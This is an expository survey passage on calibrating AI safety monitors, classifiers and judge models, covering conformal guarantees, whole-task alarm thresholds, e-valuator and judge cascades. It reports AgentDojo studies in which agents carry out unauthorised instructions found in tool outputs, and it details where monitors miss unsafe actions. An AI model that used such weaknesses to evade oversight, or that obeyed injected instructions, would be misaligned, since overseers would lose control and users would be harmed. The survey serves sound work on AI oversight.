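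A monitor checks a long task many times. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, prove that the miss rate for single states also applies to whole runs if calibration uses the state at which each run first became unsafe. This is because a run goes unflagged only if the monitor raises no alarm at any step, including the one where the run became unsafe. The guarantee does not extend to false alarms, since every extra check is another chance to raise one.

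They also give a rule for choosing α. If a share β of runs becomes unsafe, at most αβ of all runs become unsafe without a warning. An overseer who expects 1 percent of runs to be unsafe, and will accept one unflagged unsafe run in 10,000, needs α = 0.01.

### Why no method can promise this for every single case

Label-conditional coverage is still an average over all unsafe cases. If 5 percent of unsafe prompts ask for help with biological weapons, the system could miss all of them and still meet a 95 percent guarantee. An overseer would ideally want conditional coverage, a guarantee that holds for each individual prompt.

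Vovk proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can usefully guarantee coverage for each individual prompt. Suppose a method usually returns {safe} for a certain prompt. Imagine a second world that differs only in a tiny region around that prompt, where every correct label is "unsafe". If the region is small enough, the calibration set will almost never contain a case from it, so the method almost always gets the same data and returns the same sets in both worlds. To meet a 90 percent guarantee in the second world, the sets for that prompt must include "unsafe" at least 90 percent of the time, so they must in the first world too. The same argument applies to "safe", so the sets must usually contain both labels, which doesn't help anyone decide whether the prompt is safe.

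With two labels and α = 0.1, the sets would contain at least 1.8 labels on average. Purely random scores give exactly that average, so the overseer would learn nothing from the classifier. Prompts that recur often are an exception, because the overseer can calibrate on past labels for the same prompt, but long conversations almost never recur word for word.

A weaker guarantee would be 95 percent coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 10 percent of cases. Requiring 99.5 percent coverage overall achieves this, because even if all the misses fell in one such group, they would be at most 5 percent of it. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, proved for numerical predictions that essentially no method can do better than this crude fix, because there are too many possible groups. With 95 percent coverage overall,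 for example, the 5 percent of cases that the sets miss and an equal number of covered cases could form a group with only 50 percent coverage.

### Groups chosen in advance

The overseer can keep the promise if the groups are named before calibration. If the groups don't overlap, the overseer can calibrate a separate threshold for each, as with labels. But a prompt can be both in Welsh and about medicine, and then it is unclear which group's threshold applies.

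Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, solve this by giving each group a weight and adding up the weights of all the groups a case belongs to. The sum is the threshold for that case. Quantile regression chooses the weights so that the right share of scores falls below the threshold in every group at once, and the fit includes the new case with each candidate label in turn. For every group G on the list,

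1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) · P(G)),

where P(G) is the share of cases in the group. With ten groups, 9,999 calibration cases and α = 0.1, a group that makes up 5 percent of cases gets between 90 and 92 percent coverage. For a group that makes up 0.5 percent, the upper limit is above 100 percent, so the sets might contain both labels every time. Small groups keep their guarantee, but they may get little useful information from it.

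These groups depend only on the input. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to overlapping groups defined by inputs and labels together, such as unsafe prompts in Welsh. This version fits an overseer's problem best, but it needs enough labelled unsafe cases in each group. A list of groups made in advance also won't include a kind of attack that nobody has thought of.

Equal coverage also doesn't ensure equal outcomes. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments with human decision-makers that sets with equal coverage across groups led to more unequal decisions than sets with only marginal coverage.

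### Abstaining can make the weakest group worse off

Abstention can magnify disparities between groups, although an overseer might expect it to protect the groups a classifier handles badly by passing difficult cases to people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested this on five datasets in which classifiers rely on misleading cues. In one, a classifier meant to detect fluid around the lungs in X-rays could instead detect the tubes used to treat it, and so miss the fluid in patients who had not yet been treated.

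Abstaining on low-confidence cases raised average accuracy on all five datasets. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, answering half as many cases raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent in the weakest group and from 77 to 95 percent in the next weakest. But on a set of celebrity photographs, the weakest group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more. On the other three datasets, including one of toxic online comments, the weakest group's accuracy rose at some confidence thresholds and fell at others.

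The explanation involves the margin, which is the classifier's confidence, made negative if the answer is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins closest to zero. Suppose the margins in a group follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If the mean is 1, removing all margins between −1 and 1 raises accuracy from 84 percent to 96 percent. If the mean is −0.25, the same step lowers accuracy from 40 percent to 32 percent, because most of the confident answers are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstention raises accuracy if it starts above 50 percent and lowers it if it starts below.

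A classifier is likely to catch fewer than half of some types of unsafe prompt, especially those written to look harmless. For those types, sending its least confident verdicts to reviewers can leave a higher error rate among the ones it handles alone. Jones and colleagues largely fixed this problem by training models to do well on their worst group, after which abstention helped every group. But this training requires group labels.

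A more recent approach sets error limits for each group after training. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) keeps every group's error rate within the same limit, but groups for which the model makes more errors get fewer answers. By the earlier formula for minimum abstention, a 10 percent target requires abstaining on at least 22 percent of cases in a group with a 30 percent error rate, and on about 2 percent in a group with a 12 percent error rate. This difference is reasonable if a person reviews the cases where the model abstains, but less so if the user simply gets no answer.

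A low error rate in a group can therefore mean that the system rarely answered. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, reports each group's acceptance rate next to its error rate, and omits the error rate for groups with fewer than 25 answered images. Even with no errors in 25 answers, the true error rate could be as high as about 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

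### Events too rare to see

All of these methods need examples of the dangerous case. A well-trained language model might give an unsafe answer to a particular prompt once in a million attempts, and an overseer who samples ten answers will almost certainly see none.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many responses to a prompt it takes to get an unsafe one. For each new prompt, the method returns a lower bound on this number that should hold for, say, 90 percent of prompts. If each response independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, the ideal bound is 106, because there is a 90 percent chance that the first 105 responses are all safe.

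Sampling often stops before anything unsafe appears. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and the method borrows from the statistical techniques they use for it.

1. Train a model to predict, from the prompt alone, how many responses it will take to get an unsafe one. The model gives a range of estimates, from cautious to optimistic.
2. For each calibration prompt, choose a maximum number of responses from these estimates. Then decide at random whether to sample up to that number or skip the prompt. Stopping halfway would waste samples, because it might not show whether the bound was right.
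3. Weight each sampled prompt by one over its probability of selection, so that a prompt with a 1 in 4 chance counts four times.
4. Pick the most optimistic level of estimate at which, by this weighted count, the bound fails for at most 10 percent of prompts, and so does every more cautious level.

The overseer has a fixed budget of responses, so prompts that need more responses get a lower probability of selection. To minimise the average weight, the overseer makes that probability proportional to one over the square root of the number of responses the prompt needs. A prompt that needs 100 times as many responses as another is a tenth as likely to be selected, provided that neither probability reaches its limit of one.

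Davidov and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B, a small older model, with about 100,000 sentence openings from a toxicity benchmark. They generated about 30 million completions and labelled them with a toxicity classifier. Coverage stayed close to the 90 percent target at every budget they tried. Uncalibrated bounds were too cautious, and bounds from a simpler method of allocating the budget failed when the budget was small.

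The formal guarantee is weaker than these results because it subtracts a margin from the 90 percent. The margin grows with the ratio of the largest allowed bound to the average number of samples per prompt. With about 20,000 calibration prompts and 95 percent confidence, the margin is about 3 percentage points at a ratio of 1 and 9 points at a ratio of 5. At a ratio of 100 it exceeds 100 points, so the guarantee is empty. An overseer who can draw only an average of ten samples per prompt therefore can't certify that a model will give a thousand safe responses in a row.

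The guarantee is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over prompts. It allows the bound to fail for one prompt in ten, and those could be the most dangerous ones. One of the main uses Davidov and colleagues propose is to give stricter checks to prompts with low bounds. But they warn that when an overseer picks out prompts with especially high or low bounds, the overseer can't assume that 90 percent of those bounds hold.

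## How are alarms from monitors and safety classifiers calibrated?

A monitor that follows a long task scores it after every step, and one bad score can stop the work. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of safe steps and these errors are independent. A safe task of ten steps then finishes without an alarm with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so about 40 percent of such tasks set off a false alarm. The share is about 23 percent for tasks of five steps and 64 percent for tasks of twenty.

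*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) points out that a monitor's false alarm rate per step doesn't determine its rate per task. If a monitor has a 5 percent false alarm rate at each step and the errors fall on the same tasks every time, the rate per task is also 5 percent. If no task ever gets more than one false alarm, the rate reaches 50 percent after ten steps. Lowering the rate per step to 0.5 percent would bring the rate per task back to about 5 percent, but only if errors are independent and tasks have ten steps. Calibrating on whole tasks doesn't require either condition.

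### One threshold for a whole task

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple monitor of this kind.

1. After each step, a verifier (a model that scores the work so far) gives a probability that the output is safe. A step can be one token, one line of reasoning or one turn in a conversation.
2. The alarm sounds the first time this score falls below a threshold λ. The system can then stop the output or escalate it to a stronger verifier or a person.
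3. To choose λ, the overseer collects finished outputs that people or a trusted model have labelled, and notes the lowest score in each safe one.
4. The overseer takes the largest λ that keeps the false alarm rate within the target, using either conformal risk control or an upper confidence bound.

A safe output sets off the alarm exactly when its lowest score is below λ. Each output therefore counts once, no matter how many steps it has or how strongly its scores depend on each other.

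Suppose the overseer has 99 safe outputs and a target false alarm rate of 5 percent. Conformal risk control then allows four false alarms among them, by the formula given earlier. If we take the lowest score from each output and the five smallest are 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.22, the threshold is 0.22. Choosing the threshold this way keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5 percent on average over calibration sets.

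For 95 percent confidence in the one threshold the overseer will use, an exact binomial bound allows only one false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 0.11. Schirmer and colleagues use a slightly more cautious bound, which would allow none and lower the threshold to 0.08. An unsafe output whose lowest score is 0.17 would set off the alarm at a threshold of 0.22 but not at 0.11 or 0.08.

The overseer can instead calibrate on unsafe outputs to control missed detections, though this usually means more false alarms. When Schirmer and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems, the missed detection rate stayed within its target.

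Calibrating on whole tasks also needs fewer labels, according to calculations in *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a theory of software that blocks an agent's actions before they take effect. Suppose an overseer wants at most a 5 percent chance that an unsafe action gets through during a 20-step task. Dividing the 5 percent evenly allows 0.25 percent per step, and calibrating a threshold that strict requires at least 399 unsafe actions. Calibrating on whole tasks requires at least 19 tasks, although these must be exchangeable with future tasks as wholes.

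### Testing the whole score history

The single-threshold monitor ignores everything except the lowest score, but several mediocre scores in a row may be better evidence of trouble than one bad score. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, test the whole sequence instead. They compare how likely the scores so far would be in a run that ends in failure and in a run that succeeds:

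M_t = p₀(s₁, …, s_t) / p₁(s₁, …, s_t).

Here p₀ is the probability of these scores in failing runs, and p₁ is their probability in successful runs. The ratio starts at 1 and rises as the scores become more like those of a failing run.

In an invented example, a verifier independently scores each step "high" or "low". Low scores make up 60 percent of the scores in failing runs and 20 percent in successful ones. Each low score therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio of failure to success by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each high score multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Starting from 1, the sequence low, low, high, low takes the ratio to 3, 9, 4.5 and 13.5.

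In a successful run, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1, so on average the ratio doesn't grow. Ville's inequality (1939) then guarantees that the ratio in a successful run has at most probability α of ever reaching 1/α, however long the run lasts. At α = 0.1 the alarm sounds at 10, so the monitor would stop the run above at its fourth step. An alarm with a single threshold on the raw score would be nearly useless here, because it would have to sound at every low score or never, and 89 percent of successful ten-step runs contain at least one low score.

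Nobody knows the two distributions in practice, and real scores do depend on each other. E-valuator therefore estimates the ratio. For each step, a simple classifier uses the scores so far to estimate the probability g that the run will succeed. If a share π of all runs succeed, Bayes' rule gives

M_t = (1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

If 80 percent of runs succeed and g has fallen to 0.3, the ratio is 2.33 × 4, or 9.3. The odds of failure are 9.3 times what they were before the run began.

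An estimated ratio can drift upwards even in successful runs, and then Ville's inequality no longer applies. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore take a second batch of successful runs, record the highest ratio in each, and use the binomial distribution to set the threshold. The false alarm guarantee then holds even if the ratio is poorly estimated, but the monitor will catch fewer failures. They add that swapping the roles of failing and successful runs would give a guarantee on missed detections, although Schirmer and colleagues write that e-valuator can't provide one.

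This step is needed even when the verifier's probabilities are well calibrated. Sadhuka and colleagues give an extreme example, worked out here for 20,000 runs. The verifier assigns 19,800 of them a 0.5 percent chance of success, and 99 of those succeed. It assigns the other 200 a 50 percent chance, and 100 of those succeed. These probabilities are perfectly calibrated, but an overseer who stops every run with less than a 1 percent chance of success would stop 99 of the 199 runs that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate of about 50 percent.

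### Which rule catches more, and how soon?

Sadhuka and colleagues tested e-valuator on six sets of mathematics and factual questions. On HotpotQA, where answering takes several facts, they obtained these results with a 40 percent false alarm target:

| Rule for stopping a run | False alarm rate | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Likelihood ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
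| Likelihood ratio, calibrated threshold (e-valuator) | 31% | 78% |
| Raw score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

The likelihood-ratio rule stopped more than twice as many failing runs as the raw-score rule, the only other rule that met the target. But their false alarm rates weren't equal, and the raw-score rule's was only 12%, well below the 40% allowed. One possible reason for this low rate is that the scores were coarse. For the agents that used tools, the verifier wrote its probability as text, and models that do this tend to repeat a few round numbers. If many successful runs share the same lowest score, no threshold can separate them, and a cautious rule has to let them all continue.

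Schirmer and colleagues gave four monitors the same scores and calibration data. Two used a single threshold, set by conformal risk control or by a confidence bound. The other two were versions of e-valuator, one with Ville's threshold and one with a calibrated threshold.

The data came from three sources. The first was MATH, a set of competition problems. Two older models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B, wrote step-by-step solutions and solved 90 percent and 26 percent of the problems, respectively. A process reward model, trained to judge single steps of reasoning, supplied the scores. The second source, FineHarm, contains single responses, some of them harmful. The verifier was a small model whose developers had trained it on FineHarm to score every token. The third source, the Anthropic red-teaming data, consists of conversations in which testers tried to get harmful answers from a language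 model. Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored each turn.

False alarms stayed within the target in every test but one. E-valuator with Ville's threshold exceeded the 5 and 10 percent targets on Mistral-7B's solutions, presumably because its estimated ratio was inaccurate.

| Data | Unsafe or incorrect outputs detected | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Conformal risk control caught more than the confidence bound, which was level with calibrated e-valuator | About half of the steps for a single threshold, much longer for e-valuator |
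| FineHarm | Nearly all, with the single-threshold monitors ahead | Shorter for a single threshold |
| Anthropic red-teaming | Less than 80%, with calibrated e-valuator ahead | Shorter for a single threshold |

The finding on delay contradicts Sadhuka and colleagues. In their own test on MATH, with a 30 percent target, e-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for every alternative.

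Some of this conflict may come from how the two groups measure delay. Schirmer and colleagues average only over the unsafe outputs that a monitor catches. For example, in 100 failing runs of ten steps each, monitor A might stop 40 runs at step 3, while monitor B stops the same 40 at step 3 and another 40 at step 8. Averaged over caught runs only, A's delay is 30 percent of the run and B's is 55 percent, although B never stops a run later than A does. Sadhuka and colleagues report the average length of failing runs. If runs that the monitor never stops count at their full length, A averages 7.2 steps and B averages 6.4, so the order reverses.

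The two groups also used different models and verifiers, so their results don't show which rule is better. The single threshold is easier to adopt, because e-valuator needs enough runs of every length and extra calibration data to estimate its ratios. An overseer with noisy or coarse scores has good reason to try both rules and compare how many unsafe outputs each catches at the same false alarm rate.

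On MATH, Sadhuka and colleagues saved 16 percent of the tokens by stopping runs early, but the share of problems solved fell from 57 to 49 percent because the monitor also stopped runs that would have succeeded. The other rules needed more than 98 percent of the tokens to reach similar accuracy.

### Why good ranking does not make a usable alarm

Developers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

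AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but an overseer uses only one, usually one that gives few false alarms. Suppose a monitor scores every unsafe case as more suspicious than 92 percent of the safe cases and less suspicious than the other 8 percent. The AUROC is then 0.92, but any threshold with a false alarm rate below 8 percent misses every unsafe case.

Gao found a real monitor that behaved much like this. Gao studied monitors that read activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent finds unauthorised instructions in the results its tools return. The agent was an older model with 7 billion parameters. After the agent had read such a result, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would carry out the instruction.

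The agent attempted each case ten times. Gao set the thresholds from 100 calibration cases, using the most suspicious score among the safe attempts in each case, so that the false alarm rate was measured per case rather than per attempt. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 for single attempts. At a target false alarm rate of 5 percent, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt, and at 10 percent it detected four.

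This was a secondary monitor in the study, but the main ones did little better at the 5 percent setting, catching one or two of the 38. At the 10 percent setting they caught 20 to 22, but raised false alarms on 19 to 20 percent of the cases with safe attempts. Gao calculates that the monitor that used activations alone had about a 0.2 percent chance of raising so many false alarms if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The likely cause is therefore a distribution shift between the two sets of tasks.

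Before the test, Gao set a minimum of 40 unsafe cases. There were only 38, so Gao labels the result as having insufficient support. The shortfall hardly matters for the monitor that detected none, because its true detection rate is at most about 8 percent at 95 percent confidence. The choice of ten attempts matters more. When Gao recalibrated using only the first attempt at each case, a monitor that read just the visible text caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5 percent setting, compared with 2 of 38 for ten attempts. An overseer whose agents try each task once therefore can't rely on the ten-attempt figures.

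Gao ran three other tests. The table gives the results for monitors that combine activations with the visible text.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detected at the 5% setting | Detected at the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a user's request is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Whether an agent will follow an unauthorised instruction (AgentDojo) | 0.799 | 3% | 58% |
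| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

In the high-stakes test, the false alarm rates were 0.7 and 2.3 percent, well below the limits. The calibration set had only 69 cases without high stakes, so the confidence bound had to be conservative. A larger set might have raised detection. The web agent test had 23 safe calibration cases, fewer than the 29 needed for the 10 percent setting, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention because a false alarm rate of zero would look like a success.

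A monitor with a higher AUROC can be a worse alarm. In an exploratory analysis of the refusal test, Gao trained a monitor to rank well only where false alarms are rare. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10 percent setting rose from 78 to 81 percent, with fewer false alarms. For a version aimed at the 5 percent setting, detection fell from 72 to 57 percent. An overseer choosing between monitors should therefore compare their detection rates at a false alarm rate the overseer can tolerate.

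### Safety classifiers that return only a verdict

If a safety classifier returns a probability, an overseer can treat it as a monitor with a single step. But some classifiers return only "safe" or "unsafe", so the overseer has no threshold to adjust.

Ray tested Llama Guard 3, an older classifier for harmful content, in this form. On a small hand-made set of agent actions, it flagged 85 percent of the policy violations and 9 percent of the permitted actions. On instructions from AgentDojo, it flagged 54 percent of the violations and 10 percent of the permitted tasks. At these rates, if 1 percent of 10,000 such instructions were violations, it would catch 54 of the 100 violations and raise about 990 false alarms. The AgentDojo instructions included only 35 violations, so the true detection rate could be from about 37 to 71 percent.

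Ray attributes the weak result to a mismatch between Llama Guard's categories and the test's definition of unsafe. The categories describe harmful content, but an instruction to send a file to a new address can break an agent's rules without containing anything harmful. An overseer therefore needs detection rates for violations of their own policy.

Language models that give a risk score from 0 to 100 do have a threshold to calibrate, but calibration helped little on this dataset. Ray used half of the 35 violations to set a threshold for each of 23 judge models, aiming to miss at most 5 percent of violations. That target requires at least 19 violations for calibration, and half of 35 is too few, so all 23 models had to block everything. With a 10 percent target, Gemma-2-9B, an older model, missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of permitted tasks.

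*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) adds a confidence score from a second model, the correctness model, which takes the prompt and the classifier's verdict and estimates whether the verdict is right. The method is meant for services whose privacy rules stop staff from reading users' prompts, so nobody can label the traffic. The correctness model's training examples come from other, labelled datasets.

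The test used 13 datasets of harmful requests, attempts to manipulate a model, and ordinary prompts, with each dataset in turn serving as the unseen traffic. Averaged over the datasets, three open-weight safety classifiers gave the right verdict 58, 68 and 69 percent of the time. The best correctness models, which used GPT-5.4 with a few labelled examples in its prompt, correctly identified 84, 79 and 83 percent of those verdicts as right or wrong.

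With two labels, calling a verdict wrong is the same as giving the opposite verdict. A correctness model that is right 84 percent of the time is therefore also a safety classifier with 84 percent accuracy. The improvement comes from a more capable model reading the prompt, and an overseer who can run that model on every prompt could use its verdicts directly.

CorrectGuard is better used for abstention. GPT-5.4 didn't supply usable probabilities, so Faulkner and colleagues ranked its verdicts with smaller models, some fine-tuned for the purpose. The best acceptance rates for the three classifiers were between 24 and 36 percent when at most 10 percent of accepted verdicts could be wrong, and between 37.5 and 52 percent when the limit was 15 percent.

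These error rates were measured on test data, so an overseer can't count on them for new traffic. Faulkner and colleagues used the test labels to find how many verdicts the system could accept, but the setting they describe has no such labels. The overseer can't rely on the estimated probabilities either, because even the best correctness model had a calibration error of about 0.21 on unseen datasets. The ranking transfers to new datasets better than the probabilities do, so the system can still send the most doubtful verdicts to a stronger classifier where privacy rules allow it.

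Under stricter privacy rules, where the correctness model received only a noisy binary fingerprint of each prompt, the acceptance rate at a 10 percent error rate fell to 14 percent for one classifier and below 2 percent for the other two.

### When an alarm blocks the action

Calibration usually relies on recordings of an agent that no monitor interrupted. Once a monitor starts blocking actions, the agent may act differently, and the error rates measured on those recordings may no longer apply.

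Ray ran an older agent with 7 billion parameters through 949 AgentDojo tasks, with and without a judge model that could block its tool calls. Without the judge, the agent carried out the unauthorised instruction in 45 tasks. With a 3-billion-parameter judge it did so in 4, but that judge blocked 78 percent of all tool calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. A 7-billion-parameter judge with a higher threshold blocked 12 percent of calls, and the agent carried out the unauthorised instruction in 30 tasks. The drop from 45 to 30 could be due to chance.

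A second experiment compared results on the same 389 tasks with and without blocking. The smaller judge prevented the unauthorised action in 34 tasks, but in 5 others the agent carried it out only when the judge was running. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs, but an overseer can only find out how many unsafe actions a blocking monitor prevents by testing the agent with the monitor on.

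### What calibration cannot add

Calibration sets the error rate of an alarm, but it can't supply information that the signal lacks. Ray states this as a theorem, based on the Neyman-Pearson lemma. For a given set of information about a case, each missed detection rate has a minimum false alarm rate that no rule, combination of models or added layer can beat using only that information. A likelihood-ratio test reaches this minimum, as does a threshold on a score that ranks cases in the same order as the likelihood ratio. When e-valuator catches more than a single threshold at the same false alarm rate, it does so by using the score history that the threshold discards.

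Schirmer and colleagues measured how much the signal matters by replacing the verifier with the lowest probability that Mistral-7B gave to any of its own tokens in each step of a solution. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes these probabilities anyway. With a false alarm target of about 30 percent, monitors that used the verifier caught more than 90 percent of the wrong solutions, compared with about 50 percent for monitors that used the token probabilities.

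A model computes its activations from its input, so in principle a perfect reader of that input could work out everything they contain. But activations can make the information easier to use. In Gao's high-stakes test, adding activations to a simple text classifier raised detection at the 5 percent setting from 38 to 64 percent. On AgentDojo, where the text monitor included forecasts from a larger language model, adding activations brought no improvement.

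Sometimes a monitor lacks context that the overseer could supply. Ray made 123 pairs of cases in which an agent proposed exactly the same tool call. In one version the instruction came from the user, who had the authority to give it, and in the other it came from a tool's output. When judge models were shown where the instruction came from, a 7-billion-parameter model ranked the unauthorised call as riskier 97 percent of the time. A 3-billion-parameter model did so 56 percent of the time, with ties counting as half, and a 0.5-billion-parameter model gave both versions the same score every time. A judge that is shown only the call must also score both versions the same, so however the overseer calibrates it, it would have to block at least 95 percent of the authorised calls to miss at most 5 percent of the unauthorised ones.

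## Can AI judges and reward models say when a preference is unclear?

Developers often ask a judge model which of two responses is better, rather than whether one response is safe. People may disagree about which is better, and a judge that always picks a winner doesn't show that disagreement.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) let the judge abstain when its confidence is below a threshold. They treat the choice of most human annotators as the correct label and guarantee that the judge will match it on, for example, 90 percent of the comparisons it decides. They set the threshold by fixed-sequence testing with an exact binomial bound, as described earlier, so the guarantee holds for the chosen threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. They mainly added a better confidence score and a way to combine cheap and expensive judges.

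### Simulated annotators

The obvious confidence score is the probability the judge gives to its own choice. Jung and colleagues tested this score on AlpacaEval, a set of general requests to chatbots. GPT-4-turbo, one of the strongest models at the time, matched the human majority on 72 percent of comparisons, with a calibration error of 0.22. Asking it to state its confidence in words worked no better. For the much smaller Mistral-7B, the probabilities distinguished right choices from wrong ones slightly worse than chance.

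People who run human evaluations deal with doubtful comparisons by asking several annotators. Jung and colleagues imitate this with a single model.

1. Take five human annotators and five comparisons that each of them has labelled.
2. Put one annotator's comparisons in the prompt as examples and ask the judge about the new pair. Repeat this for each annotator.
3. Average the five probabilities for each response. The judge picks the response with the higher average, and that average is its confidence.

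If the five probabilities for response A are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.40 and 0.30, the confidence is 0.68. A single prompt might have given 0.95.

On AlpacaEval, this reduced GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. The AUROC for telling right choices from wrong ones rose from 0.642 to 0.723. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts, calibration error fell from 0.196 to 0.039.

It is less clear whether the method simulates annotators. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' labels with random ones, calibration error still fell to 0.113 on AlpacaEval and 0.079 on TL;DR. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore comes from averaging over several prompts, so an overseer without records of individual annotators can get much of it.

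### A cascade of judges

The cascade starts with Mistral-7B. If its confidence is below a calibrated threshold, the comparison goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If GPT-4-turbo isn't confident enough either, the system abstains. These models were current in 2024, and today's are far stronger.

Jung and colleagues ran the TL;DR test with 500 calibration comparisons, a 90 percent target and δ = 0.1, and repeated it on 1,000 random splits of the data.

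| Rule | Acceptance rate | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo decides everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo decides if its confidence is at least 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo with the laxest threshold that met the target on calibration data | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade with tested thresholds | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The third rule accepted about as many comparisons as the cascade but missed the target in more than half of the splits, because it made no allowance for chance variation in the calibration data. In the cascade, the two cheaper models made 56.5 percent of the decisions.

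The other main test used Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two chatbots. Without abstention, GPT-4-turbo matched the users' choices 78 percent of the time. With a target of 80 percent agreement with users, the cascade decided 79 percent of comparisons, and the cheaper models made 88 percent of those decisions. With an 85 percent target, it decided 63.2 percent of comparisons and met the target in 91 percent of splits.

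Simulated annotators add to the cost because each comparison takes five prompts per judge. At the 85 percent target, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With one prompt per judge, it cost 0.66 times as much as that baseline and decided 60.9 percent of comparisons. In this test, the extra prompts raised that share by 2.3 percentage points for more than four times the price.

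Jung and colleagues also collected three to five new human labels for each pair to check whether the system abstains on pairs that people find unclear. On average, 81.5 percent of annotators sided with the majority on pairs where the system abstained, compared with 90.2 percent on pairs it decided. So abstention partly tracks human disagreement, but people largely agreed on many of the pairs the system left undecided.

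### Agreement with people is not correctness

A judge that meets its target agrees with human annotators, who can be wrong. If most annotators prefer a fluent but false answer to a clumsy true one, the false answer becomes the correct label in the calibration set. The same happens if they prefer a program with a security flaw they didn't notice.

Suppose the majority of annotators is right on 80 percent of the factual comparisons that a judge decides, and the judge agrees with the majority on 90 percent of them. The judge could be right on as many as 90 percent, if it disagrees only where the majority is wrong, or on as few as 70 percent, if it disagrees only where the majority is right. An overseer can't work out the judge's accuracy from the calibration data, because they contain only the annotators' choices. For questions with a checkable answer, the overseer can calibrate on verified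 answers instead.

In the Chatbot Arena data, each human label is one user's vote rather than a majority vote. If 70 percent of users prefer response A, no judge can match a randomly chosen user more than 70 percent of the time, so a higher agreement target forces the system to abstain on many pairs where users are divided.

### Choosing among many responses

Developers often generate ten or twenty responses and ask a judge to pick the best, which makes the judge's confidence harder to interpret. With twenty responses, a top probability of 0.30 could mean a clear winner, if each of the others has 0.04 or less, or a near tie, if the next two have 0.29 and 0.28.

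In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how often agreement with people falls as confidence rises. They calculated the agreement rate at 20 confidence thresholds, then counted the pairs in which the stricter threshold had the lower rate. The share of such pairs, which they call the ranking loss, is 0 for a confidence score that ranks perfectly and about 0.5 for a random one. For Qwen2.5-72B on TL;DR, it was 0.14 with five responses, 0.24 with ten and 0.34 with twenty. For the smaller Llama-3-8B on Chatbot Arena, it reached 0.46 with twenty.

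Their remedy has two stages.

1. For each calibration case, note where the judge ranked the response that people preferred. With 999 cases and α = 0.1, take the 900th smallest rank. If that is 3, the shortlist for every new case is the judge's top three, and it contains the human favourite at least 90 percent of the time.
2. Calculate the margin between the judge's choice and the runner-up on the shortlist. If the margin reaches a threshold, accept the choice, and otherwise abstain or escalate. Fixed-sequence testing sets this threshold, using only calibration cases whose shortlist contains the favourite. Among such cases, at most a share ε of accepted choices should be wrong.

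The shortlist has the same length for every question, so the margin, not the shortlist's size, indicates which questions are unclear. The ranking loss was at most 0.08 in either stage, even with twenty responses.

Together, the stages give

P(the choice matches the human favourite | accepted) ≥ (1 − ε)(1 − α),

or 81 percent when ε and α are both 0.1. But this bound needs an extra assumption. The first stage guarantees that the shortlist contains the favourite in 90 percent of all cases, while the bound needs this to hold among the accepted ones. If the system accepts half of the cases and every faulty shortlist is among them, 20 percent of accepted cases lack the favourite and the bound falls to 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. Li and colleagues therefore assume that a larger margin never makes a faulty shortlist more likely, and their measurements roughly support this.

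An overseer can avoid the assumption by choosing the shortlist length on one set of labelled cases and testing margin thresholds on another. If every mismatch with the human favourite counts as an error, whichever stage caused it, the binomial bound applies directly to the accepted choices.

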